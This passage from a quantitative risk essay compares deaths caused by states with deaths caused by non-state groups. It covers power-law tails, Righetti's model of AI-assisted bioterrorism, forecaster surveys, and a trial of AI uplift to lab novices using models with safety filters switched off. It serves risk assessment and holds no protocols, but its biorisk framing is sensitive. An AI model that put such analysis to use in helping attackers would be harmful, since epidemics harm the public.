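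The share was low in 2025 mainly because of a massacre in the Sudanese city of El Fasher, which Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) attributes to the Sudan Founding Alliance, a paramilitary force that had captured the city. Death counts for such events are very uncertain. In the first eleven months of the year, the conflict monitor ACLED recorded just over 4,200 civilian deaths in attacks by the Rapid Support Forces, the alliance's main army, but warned that thousands more may have died.

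El Fasher also shows that "non-state" is a poor match for "diffuse". The worst non-state killers have been armies that held or were conquering territory. In Eck and Hultman's data, the five worst cases of one group in one year account for 30% of all non-state killings over 26 years. In the worst case, a rebel alliance killed about 30,000 people in 1996 in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, and took over the country the following year. The other groups on the list are the Bosnian Serbs, Islamic State and Boko Haram. Rummel's definition of democide would include killings in the areas such groups governed. Eck and Hultman also found that the number of groups that killed civilians was a poor guide to the number of deaths.

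### The ratio

The table compares deaths per year because the periods differ in length. The first three rows use the midpoint of the terrorism range, 460,000 deaths over fifty years.

| Estimate of killing by states | By states, per year | By non-state groups, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rummel's revised total (262 million) | 2.6 million | 9,200 | 285 to 1 |
| Rummel's original total (174 million) | 1.7 million | 9,200 | 190 to 1 |
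| A tenth of the original total (17 million) | 170,000 | 9,200 | 19 to 1 |
| UCDP one-sided violence, 1989–2025 | 27,000 | 8,000 | 3 to 1 |

States killed more people than non-state groups in every row, but the highest ratio of state to non-state killings is nearly a hundred times the lowest. The choice of period and definition affects the ratio more than the dispute about Rummel's sources does.

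The ratio can also be expressed as a break-even severity. If terrorism continued at its recent rate and there were also one AI-assisted attack per century, that attack would have to kill about 16 million people to match the low democide estimate. To match the high estimate, it would have to kill about 260 million, or roughly 3% of everyone now alive. No non-state attack has come close to either figure, though natural pandemics have killed more than 16 million people.

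### Does the record show that concentrated power is more dangerous?

The totals depend on both the number of actors and how much harm each one did. With about 190 states, the high estimate is about 14,000 deaths per state per year and the low estimate is about 900. Non-state groups in Eck and Hultman's data each killed an average of 310 civilians a year, but this average covers only groups that killed at least 25, while the figure for states includes peaceful states. One more actor with the powers of a state therefore looks much more dangerous than one more armed group.

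But AI could create many new capable attackers, while it is unlikely to create many new states. If the number of groups able to carry out a terrorist attack rose tenfold and nothing else changed, terrorism would kill about 92,000 people a year, or about half the low estimate for states. For terrorism to kill more people than states do, AI would have to make each attack deadlier as well as increase the number of attackers.

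People who worry about diffuse misuse expect this, and the historical totals give little reason to rule it out. If groups like Aum killed few people because they lacked the means, their record is a poor guide to a future in which technology supplies the means. The massacres in Congo and at El Fasher support this reading because they show that non-state groups will kill tens of thousands of people when they have an army. Duck of Minerva's *New Statistics on Civilian Targeting*, a blog post about a study of Uppsala's data, reports that whether an armed actor was a state made no difference to how likely it was to target civilians, or to what degree.

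In *Power to the People*, Audrey Kurth Cronin argues that dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle helped terrorists because they spread widely beyond state control, and she expects the same of today's open technologies. In a roundtable on the book (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), Deborah Avant replied that this overlooks how technology helps malevolent states, giving the examples of targeted killing by drone and online manipulation of elections.

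Chae's study offers some evidence for her side. In civil conflicts between 1990 and 2011, autocracies with stronger armed forces tended to kill more civilians, while democracies with stronger forces tended to kill fewer. Under any type of regime, stronger forces were also associated with more killing of ethnic groups excluded from power. If AI works like other kinds of military strength, it will make the worst governments more dangerous too. The historical record may therefore understate both dangers, and we can't tell from it which one it understates more.

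The choice of century also favours the case against states. People cite the twentieth century because it was so terrible, and a few regimes account for much of its total. Communist China accounts for 29% of Rummel's revised figure and colonial rule for another 19%. In UCDP's data, one-sided killing by governments since 1989 has averaged about a hundredth of Rummel's yearly rate. Part of that fall comes from UCDP's narrower definition, which would exclude Mao's famine. If rare, huge events make up most of the long-run total, 37 fairly quiet years are weak evidence that states have become safer.

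States have also prevented a great deal of killing, which counts of their victims leave out. The death toll from terrorism is low partly because states suppress it. Japanese police, for example, raided Aum's compounds within days of the Tokyo attack and ended its weapons programmes. Where governments are weak, non-state groups do more of the killing. Mexico, where drug cartels fight each other for territory, had almost 16,300 deaths from conflict between non-state groups in 2020, or 71% of the world total. Weak governments can also be brutal. Chae notes that in Somalia in 2008, poorly controlled troops shelled residential areas and murdered civilians.

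The relevant comparison is between governments with and without effective checks, because nobody who opposes concentrated control over AI is proposing to abolish the state. Rummel thought that the record settled this comparison, and that "absolute power kills absolutely". Harff replies that power permits mass killing but is not its root cause. One of Harff's examples is Saudi Arabia, which is among the most authoritarian countries in the world, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. Another is Sri Lanka, which was a democracy when its death squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 suspected rebels and sympathisers in 1989–90. These examples weaken Rummel's law, but he was still right that the very largest massacres happened under rulers whom nobody could stop.

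### Which cases resemble the AI dangers?

Few of the deaths in these totals came from events like those people fear from AI. The closest parallels to an AI-assisted attack are the Aum and September 11 attacks, in which small groups tried to kill as many strangers as possible. Much of the terrorism database consists of insurgents bombing markets and police stations during civil wars, which is little evidence of who would release a plague. The close parallels are too few, and their death tolls too varied (between zero and 3,000), to estimate a useful rate for such attacks.

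Concentrated abuse has more historical cases, but they differ widely. Established dictatorships resemble a government that adds AI to its existing surveillance. Harff attributes the greatest death tolls, in the Soviet Union, China, Nazi Germany and Cambodia, to attempts to remake society according to an ideology. Most dictatorships do not attempt this, and their main harm is oppression, which death counts do not measure. China's mass surveillance of the Uyghurs, for example, adds nothing to UCDP's figures. The expected harm of such regimes depends more on how long they last than on how many people they kill in a typical year.

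The evidence on coups is more worrying. Harff cites research by Krain showing that genocides and political mass killings often follow an abrupt change of power, when new leaders suppress their opponents. An AI-enabled coup would be such a change. But other research she cites found mass killing most likely where a regime faces a major armed challenge. A small group whose AI systems made resistance hopeless might have less reason to kill, but it would also have fewer soldiers who could refuse orders to do so. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

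Elected leaders who remove the checks on their power are a third group, and the number of people they kill varies widely. Hitler became chancellor legally and dismantled German democracy within months. Most of the elected leaders who have weakened courts and the press in recent decades have killed few people or none. If elected leaders are the most likely route to AI-enabled abuse, Rummel's average is far higher than the probable number of deaths, although the worst case is still as bad as anything in his data.

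A company that seized power through AI would have no close modern precedent. The nearest match may be some of the colonial regimes to which Rummel attributed an extra 50 million deaths, since a few outsiders with far better weapons ruled people who had no say. King Leopold II of Belgium held the Congo as his personal property, and his agents and licensed companies took hostages and murdered people to force the population to collect rubber. Leopold's profits depended on their labour, but the owners of advanced AI might not need human labour.

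## Statistics of rare, very large harms

Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare, huge events make up much of the total, as the genocide in Rwanda does in the Uppsala data. The average of past events is then a poor guide to expected harm, because it depends on whether the record happens to include one of these events.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 999 of every 1,000 attacks kill ten people each and the remaining one kills a million. The true mean is about 1,010 deaths per attack. An analyst with a record of 100 attacks has a 90% chance of seeing no large one, and would then estimate a mean of 10, about a hundredth of the true mean. If the record does include a large attack, the estimate will be at least 10,000, about ten times the true mean. These errors cancel out over many records, but the analyst has only one, and it probably understates the mean.

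### Power laws

The usual model for such harms is a power law. Above some minimum size m, the probability that an event has a size of at least x is

P(X ≥ x) = (m / x)ᵅ

The exponent α determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. If α is 1.4, events ten times as large are about 25 times rarer. Each tenfold increase in size adds 40% as much expected harm as the one before, so the total approaches a limit. If α is 0.6, events ten times as large are about four times rarer. Each tenfold increase adds 2.5 times as much expected harm as the one before, so the total grows without limit.

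The mean is therefore finite only if α is above 1. The variance, which depends on the square of the size, is finite only if α is above 2. If α is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite, but sample averages approach it very slowly.

Published exponents are easy to misread because some authors report α + 1 and others report 1/α. The table gives four estimates, all converted to α, with standard errors.

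| Events | Smallest event in the fit | α | Mean, if sizes had no upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks, 1968–2006 | 12 deaths | 1.38 ± 0.06 | Finite |
| Wars between states, 1823–2003 | 7,061 battle deaths | 0.53 ± 0.07 | Infinite |
| Wars and some mass killings, AD 1–2015 | 25,000 deaths | 0.67 ± 0.05 | Infinite |
| Epidemics, 429 BC–AD 2020 | 200,000 deaths | 0.62 ± 0.20 | Infinite |

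### Terrorist attacks

The first row comes from *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007), which covers 9,101 deadly attacks. The average attack killed about four people, and the deadliest, on the World Trade Center, killed 2,749. The paper concludes that the largest attacks belong to the same distribution as the smaller ones. In the paper's comparison, if the heights of Americans followed a power law with roughly the real average, one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

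Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how surprising September 11 was. They removed the New York attack from a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. The deadliest remaining attack killed about 500 people. They then fitted curves to thousands of random resamples of the remaining attacks and calculated how often each curve would produce at least one attack as deadly as the New York attack.

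Using a power law, Clauset and Woodard estimated a 30% chance over the forty years, or 35% (90% confidence interval 18% to 67%) when they also allowed for uncertainty about where the tail begins. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, gave 11%. The log-normal eventually falls faster than any power law, but the two look alike over the range of the data. The 2007 paper had rejected the log-normal, whereas Clauset and Woodard could not rule it out.

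They also forecast the chance of another such attack in 2012–2021. Assuming about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, they got estimates of 19% to 46% from the three curves they tried. The range was 4% to 12% for 400 attacks a year and 64% to 94% for 10,000. No attack of that size happened, which is evidence mainly against the highest estimates.

The exponent α also depends on which attacks an analyst groups together. For attacks that crossed national borders, which made up 12% of the database, α was about 0.93, too low for a finite mean. Chemical and biological attacks also had heavier tails than attacks with guns and explosives, but were so rare that they added little to the overall risk.

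### Wars, and whether they have declined

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected data on 565 conflicts that each killed at least 3,000 people. The data include some killing by governments of their own citizens, notably under Stalin and Mao, so this fit is the closest to concentrated abuse. Their estimate of α stayed below 1 in more than 99% of the tests in which they randomly removed or resampled events.

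They use the result to dispute the claim that war has declined since 1945. Conflicts with at least five million deaths have occurred about 93 years apart on average, and the gaps vary widely, so sixty years without one is weak evidence of a decline. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. He kept the dates of 95 wars between states and drew their sizes at random from the historical list. In 62% of the simulated histories, at least one period was as long and as quiet as 1940 to 2003, even though the distribution of war sizes never changed. The real quiet period would have to last about another century before it could be statistically distinguished from chance.

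Pinker replies in *Fooled by Belligerence* that the case for a decline in war rests on more than counts of wars. Countries have cut conscription and military spending relative to their economies, wars of conquest have nearly vanished, and rich states no longer plan to fight each other. He adds that war may have become less likely while the worst possible war has become worse, so he agrees with Taleb that no single number can summarise the expected damage of future wars.

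Statistical evidence also supports Pinker. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the full range of battle deaths instead of only the largest wars, and found that the distribution had probably shifted towards less deadly wars, most likely around 1950. Using the full range makes a change easier to detect, but a fall in medium-sized wars is weak evidence about the chance of a huge one. Pinker's evidence about armies and war plans is more relevant to that chance, though hard to turn into a probability.

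### Epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the same method to 72 epidemics that killed at least 1,000 people each. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for about 39% of the deaths, and without it the average falls to about 3 million.

Cirillo and Taleb estimate 1/α at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, so values below 1, which would make the mean finite, are well within the margin of error. They concede this in a footnote but think their other tests favour an infinite mean.

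Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same data and found that a log-normal fits them equally well. The estimate of α also rose with the minimum death toll, from 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000 and more than 1 at the highest thresholds. This drift would be unusual for a true power law with α below 1 but is expected for a log-normal. The list of epidemics also has large gaps, with only the Black Death recorded between 737 and 1485.

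The expected death toll depends heavily on the choice of curve. Corral estimated the final toll of an epidemic that has already killed a million people. The 18 past epidemics that killed at least a million averaged 21 million deaths, while the log-normal gave an expected toll of 109 million and the power law gave an infinite one. He accepts that there are theoretical reasons to expect a power law. A simple model of contagion produces one with α = 0.5 when each patient infects about one other on average, and public measures against a large epidemic tend to push the infection rate towards that level. But he argues that the data do not establish a power law.

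*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) uses a larger set of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. It measures intensity as deaths per year as a share of world population, and finds an α of 0.71. The number of outbreaks per year varied ninefold over the period. At the recent rate, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur about once every 400 years. If new diseases emerged three times as often, it would occur about once every 127 years.

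In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extrapolated further and estimated that a pandemic that kills most of humanity would occur on average at least once every 12,000 years. A pandemic that killed half the world's population in a year would be almost 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza, the most extreme event in their record. The data do not show that the curve continues that far.

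### The cap set by world population

No war or epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean number of deaths must be finite. To allow for this, Cirillo and Taleb stretch the scale of deaths so that the whole world population lies at infinity:

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

Here Y is the number of deaths, L the minimum size and H the world population. Z is almost equal to Y for every recorded event, so the stretching barely changes the data. They fit a power law to Z, convert it back, and calculate a "shadow mean", which includes disasters that could happen but have not.

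For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths, scaled to today's population, the sample average is 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean is 36.9 million. For epidemics above 200,000 deaths, the figures are 13.9 million and 20.1 million. Raising the cap in the war data from 7.2 to 9 billion people raises the shadow mean to 40.4 million. Cirillo and Taleb reasonably call this a small change, but a cap ten times lower would matter much more. The next table shows the mean for a power law that starts at 100,000 deaths, assuming that any event that would exceed the cap causes exactly as many deaths as the cap allows.

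| Largest possible death toll | Mean if α = 1.4 | Mean if α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 333,000 | 3.5 million |
| 800 million | 343,000 | 9.0 million |
| 8 billion | 347,000 | 22.7 million |

The cap hardly affects the mean when α = 1.4, but when α = 0.6 the mean grows by a factor of about 2.5 with each tenfold increase in the cap. In the bottom right-hand cell, about 40% of the mean comes from the one event in 875 that kills everyone.

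Corral points out that the mean depends on the form of the cap as well as its value. If events above eight billion deaths were impossible, rather than treated as extinctions, the mean in that cell would fall from 22.7 million to 13.6 million. No historical data can determine which version is right.

### The dismal theorem

The best-known argument about such tails in economics concerns climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that uncertainty about a model can create a heavy tail. Suppose damage follows a bell curve, but an analyst has to estimate the curve's spread from a few observations. The true spread might be much larger than the estimate. Averaging over all the possible spreads gives a distribution with a power-law tail. More data make this tail thinner, but no finite amount of data removes it.

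Weitzman's dismal theorem combines this tail with the assumption that the loss of welfare grows without limit as a society's consumption falls towards zero. The expected loss is then infinite, even if catastrophe is very unlikely. An analyst can make it finite by capping losses, but the result then depends mainly on the cap. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared much more about the basic ideas than about the technicalities.

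Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepts that the choice of distribution matters but argues that the theorem's conditions are too restrictive to cover most uncertain situations. The theorem implies that people would pay almost anything to remove a tiny risk of catastrophe, but they don't. For example, the United States government spent only about four million dollars a year tracking asteroids large enough to cause a mass extinction, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*. Nordhaus also expects societies to learn about a growing danger in time to change course.

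If every death counts equally, the population cap rules out an infinite expected loss from deaths, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Weitzman's practical warning still applies, because the estimate depends on a tail and a cap that nobody has observed. Nordhaus's point about learning is persuasive for a slow process such as warming, but less so for an engineered plague that spreads within weeks or a dictatorship that prevents people from changing course.

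### Which tail applies to which danger

For diffuse misuse, the share of attacks that are extremely deadly depends on the weapon. Attacks with bombs and guns have an α of about 1.4, so about one in 16,000 is at least a thousand times as deadly as the smallest in the tail. Attacks with a contagious pathogen might behave more like natural epidemics, which have an α of 0.62. At that value, about one in 70 would be that much deadlier than the smallest. AI that helped attackers switch to pathogens could therefore greatly raise expected harm even if the total number of attacks stayed the same.

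The choice between the sample average and the shadow mean can decide whether AI-assisted attacks or killing by states appears more harmful. One AI-assisted attack per century would have to kill about 16 million people to match the low estimate of democide. Large epidemics in the record killed 13.9 million people on average, which is less than that, while their shadow mean of 20.1 million is more. But the democide figure is also an average from a heavy-tailed record. If it needed the same correction as the war data, it would roughly double and again exceed the epidemic figure. Correcting only one of the two figures can therefore give either result, depending on which one.

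A natural epidemic is also an imperfect model for an attack. Many attempts would fail before they infected anyone, and modern medicine might contain others. But someone who designed a pathogen to kill could try to avoid the weaknesses that limit natural ones.

Concentrated abuse can have a heavy tail in duration as well as in deaths, and duration, unlike deaths, is not capped by world population. If a regime has a known 5% chance of falling each year, it lasts 20 years on average. If there is a one in ten chance that AI has cut that yearly chance to 0.1%, the expected duration rises to 118 years, of which 100 come from the unlikely case.

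Weitzman's mechanism has its full effect when analysts know only that a regime's yearly chance of collapse is between zero and 5%, and treat every value in that range as equally likely. The expected duration is then infinite, and the regime has a 2% chance of lasting at least a thousand years. If the yearly chance of collapse were known to be 2.5%, the middle of the range, that probability would be about one in 100 billion. Estimates of the expected harm from entrenchment therefore depend heavily on whether analysts allow for a yearly chance of collapse close to zero, and on how many future years they include.

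### When a new technology changes the tail

All these fits assume that future events come from the same distribution as past ones. Clauset and Woodard say this assumption is unlikely to hold in the long term, partly because technology changes. Their data include only attacks that happened despite the prevention efforts of the time, so the estimates also assume that prevention stays about as effective.

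A simple model shows how AI might change the exponent. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) describes an explanation by Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, in which states and terrorists compete over which plots become real attacks. Suppose that a plot's potential death toll grows exponentially at rate g while the attackers prepare, and that its chance of remaining undiscovered shrinks exponentially at rate f. Attack sizes then follow a power law with

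α = f / g

If α is 1.4 and AI lets plots grow 50% faster, α would fall to 0.93, which is too low for the mean to be finite. Among attacks that kill at least ten people, those that kill 10,000 or more would become about 25 times as common. If AI surveillance also helped the authorities discover plots 50% faster, α would return to 1.4, but a government could use the same surveillance against its opponents.

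Past attacks can give an estimate of the ratio of f to g before AI, but not of how much AI will change either rate. The same is true of the cap. Cirillo and Taleb note that a war in ancient Italy could not have reached Australia, whereas today's weapons and connections could make a war global. AI-enabled coups don't even have an old exponent to adjust, because the data on death tolls and durations of past dictatorships come from regimes that needed people to carry out their orders.

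## Risk models and trials of AI-assisted attacks

Records of past attacks can't show how many more people will be able to carry out an attack with AI's help. Some researchers therefore divide an attack into steps, estimate how AI would change each step, and multiply the results. Trials can test part of this by measuring whether AI helps untrained people with laboratory work.

### A model of lone attackers

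Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk that one person or a very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic. The model leaves out states, larger terrorist groups and agents such as anthrax, so it covers only part of diffuse misuse. It multiplies six factors:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of that smaller group whom nobody would catch or otherwise stop. R is the chance per year that such a person attempts an attack, E is the chance that an attack starts an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, and D is the number of deaths in such an epidemic.

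Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for about 150,000 people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates"), and 200 million others. He then supposes that AI passes two tests. The first is a trial in which AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months. In the second, judges rate graduates' AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory.

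The table gives his results, with 90% intervals in brackets. The AI column assumes that nobody adds new safeguards.

| | Baseline | With AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
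| Reviewers' median chance per year | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Reviewers' median expected deaths per year | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The reviewers were six subject experts and five superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions). They read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before giving their own figures, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be. They disagreed considerably with each other, and for some factors one reviewer's whole range was above another's.

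In a further scenario, AI also helps discover new viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only a little more, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000. Most of the increase in expected deaths comes from Righetti's assumption that the average epidemic would kill 10 million people instead of 2.5 million.

### One column worked through

The calculation for science graduates, using Righetti's central values, is:

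| | Baseline | With AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group (A) | 20 million | 20 million |
| Share able to make a virus (L) | 1% | 11% |
| Share of those not stopped (O) | 26% | 26% |
| Capable actors | 52,000 | 572,000 |
| Chance that each tries in a year (R) | 0.03 in a million | 0.06 in a million |
| Attacks per year | 0.0016 | 0.034 |
| Chance that an attack starts an epidemic (E) | 20% | 20% |
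| Epidemics per year | 0.0003 | 0.007 |
| Deaths per epidemic (D) | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 780 | 17,000 |

AI raises this group's risk 22-fold, because eleven times as many graduates could make a virus and each is twice as likely to try.

The third row of Righetti's summary table is labelled the wrong way round. It gives 67% for the biologists and 33% for the other groups as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", which would make trained biologists the easiest attackers to stop. That reading also gives 2.8 million capable actors in the AI scenario and a risk of 2.4% a year, far above his results. A more detailed table in the same report gives 65%, 26% and 26% as success rates. Using those rates gives 1.1 million capable actors and a risk of 1.1% a year, close to what he reports. The mistake is easy to miss because both readings give a baseline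 risk of about 0.16% or 0.17%.

The column also gives 17,000 deaths for graduates alone, more than the 14,000 that Righetti reports for all three groups together. The figures differ because his results are medians from 100,000 simulations with skewed inputs, in which most values are fairly low and a few are very high. His range for deaths per epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million. A log-normal curve with that range has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million, so the 2.5 million in his table is close to the mean. Multiplying by it gives a higher answer than the median of the simulations. Adding the groups together causes a further mismatch, since the median of a sum generally differs from the sum of the medians.

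Expected harm is a mean, so Righetti's medians understate it. If his results roughly follow a log-normal distribution, the intervals imply a mean of about 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and 60,000 with AI. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000. Terrorism of all kinds has killed about 9,200 people a year, and the low estimate for killings by states is 170,000 a year.

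The mean also depends on the largest epidemics. Righetti found that most sources implied a mean of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but only 0.4 million to 1.1 million when he excluded epidemics with more than 100 million deaths.

### Why risk rises less than the number of capable actors

In Righetti's model, AI raises the number of capable actors elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people have no training in laboratory biology, and he assumes that such people are much less likely to attempt an attack. At baseline, trained biologists make up about a sixth of capable actors but account for about three quarters of the risk, and AI only doubles the number of them who could succeed.

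The sevenfold increase also depends on a guess about motivation. Righetti doubles the chance that people outside the biologist group try, because more people may attempt something that AI has made easier. Without that change, the increase is slightly more than fourfold.

In the model, the effects of skill and motivation multiply. If AI raised only the graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If only their chance of trying rose, to one in a million, expected deaths would stay below 33,000 a year. With both changes, they would exceed 100,000 a year.

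### How good are the inputs?

The number of people in each group is the best-supported factor, since it comes largely from statistics on degrees and wealth. The others need more judgement. For laboratory success, Righetti assumes that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. His reference classes for the share not stopped include 48 recorded attempts by individuals to obtain biological agents, of which 10 succeeded. He adjusts such figures upwards because someone skilled enough to make a virus is probably also better than average at avoiding detection.

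The chance that an attack starts an epidemic is the product of three estimates: a 40% chance that at least one known virus could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker chooses such a virus, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, rounded to about 20%. Experts fall into two camps on the first estimate, so few of them hold a view close to the average.

The weakest input is the number of people who would try. Righetti found about two cases in a thirty-year period where people with science degrees might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could, which he converts to 0.01 attempts per million graduates per year. Plots to kill American presidents suggest about 0.1 per million, and some survey answers were as high as 100, which he thinks may reflect a misunderstanding of the question. He settles on 0.03, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3.

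Public records may miss many attempts. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year in the United States intend to use the poison ricin, over thirty times the rate in public records. A trial cannot measure how many people want to cause an epidemic, although governments may know more than they publish.

### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

Another approach is to ask forecasters for the overall risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters on how likely humans are to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. That increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200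 more expected deaths a year, and far more if such epidemics usually kill millions.

These percentages are not directly comparable with Righetti's. His model counts smaller epidemics, from 10,000 deaths, but only those that lone attackers cause.

Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level after 2030. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. AI had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

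The risk is not necessarily 1.5% now, because participants who expected this ability in the 2030s may have imagined an AI that was also much better at everything else. Another panel answered a very similar question later in 2025, after o3 had passed the test, and its median was again 0.3%. The test score seems to have been a weaker sign of danger than the first panel assumed.

The median expert in the survey put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also had to keep the leading models closed and guard them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and if suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures together would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. Keeping models closed gives their owners more control, while DNA screening makes attacks harder without restricting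 access to AI. The 0.4% estimate assumes both, so the effect of screening alone can't be determined from it.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with certain safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus.

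Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

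A standard calculation from the numbers of successes puts the upper limit of AI's benefit at about 7 percentage points. Mid-2025 models therefore probably fell short of Righetti's 10-point threshold, though his test concerns a different virus and allows three months.

In Righetti's model, if AI made everyone except the trained biologists 1.4 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory (the pooled estimate) and changed nothing else, the yearly risk of an epidemic would rise by about 10%. With the upper limit of 2.62, it would rise by about 40%. These increases are modest because the biologists account for most of the baseline risk. The trial did not test people with their training, so it can't confirm or refute Righetti's assumption that AI would double the biologists' success rate.

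Novices gain much more from AI when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Models can do even better on their own. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the laboratory trial had access to similarly capable models, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

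### How forecasters revised their estimates

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. This was the later panel, whose median estimate of the probability of a human-caused outbreak was 0.3%. The next table compares the panel's predictions for the three core tasks with what happened.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
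|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists overestimated novices the most, despite knowing the most about the work, but there were only 17 of them, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance. After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Their median estimate of the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 lowering their estimate, 30 leaving it unchanged and nine raising it.

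The revision was small given how surprising the result was. One likely reason is that "human-caused" here includes laboratory accidents and attacks by states and experts, none of which depend on whether novices can do laboratory work. The forecasters' answers about future trials fit this explanation. If a repeat found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%. A fivefold gain in novices' success would therefore only about double the estimated overall risk.

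The forecasters expected slow progress, with 7% of the AI group succeeding in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in 2030. Their record gives little reason for confidence in these figures, since the 2025 survey underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a test and this panel overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory.

### Was the problem the novices' hands or the AI's advice?

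The novices might have been held back by a lack of hands-on skill, in which case better models would help them only slowly, or by bad advice from the AI, in which case newer models could make a large difference. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined this question using the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks.

For one of the core tasks, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, of whom only 12 (21%) completed the task. Many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those, so the low completion rate was weaker evidence of poor practical skill than it first seemed. Only 29 people used both the right materials and a method that could work. The success rate at the practical step may therefore have been as high as 41%.

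The higher figure could be too high, since people who made the right choices may also have been better at practical work, but the reanalysis still weakens the view that manual skill was the main barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit, but better advice on a computer does not yet show that people would succeed more often in the laboratory.

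*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, drawing on about sixty years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills and that governments shouldn't rely on attackers' inexperience. The trial gives this argument mixed support. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a basic skill, but fewer than one in ten people in either group completed the core sequence.

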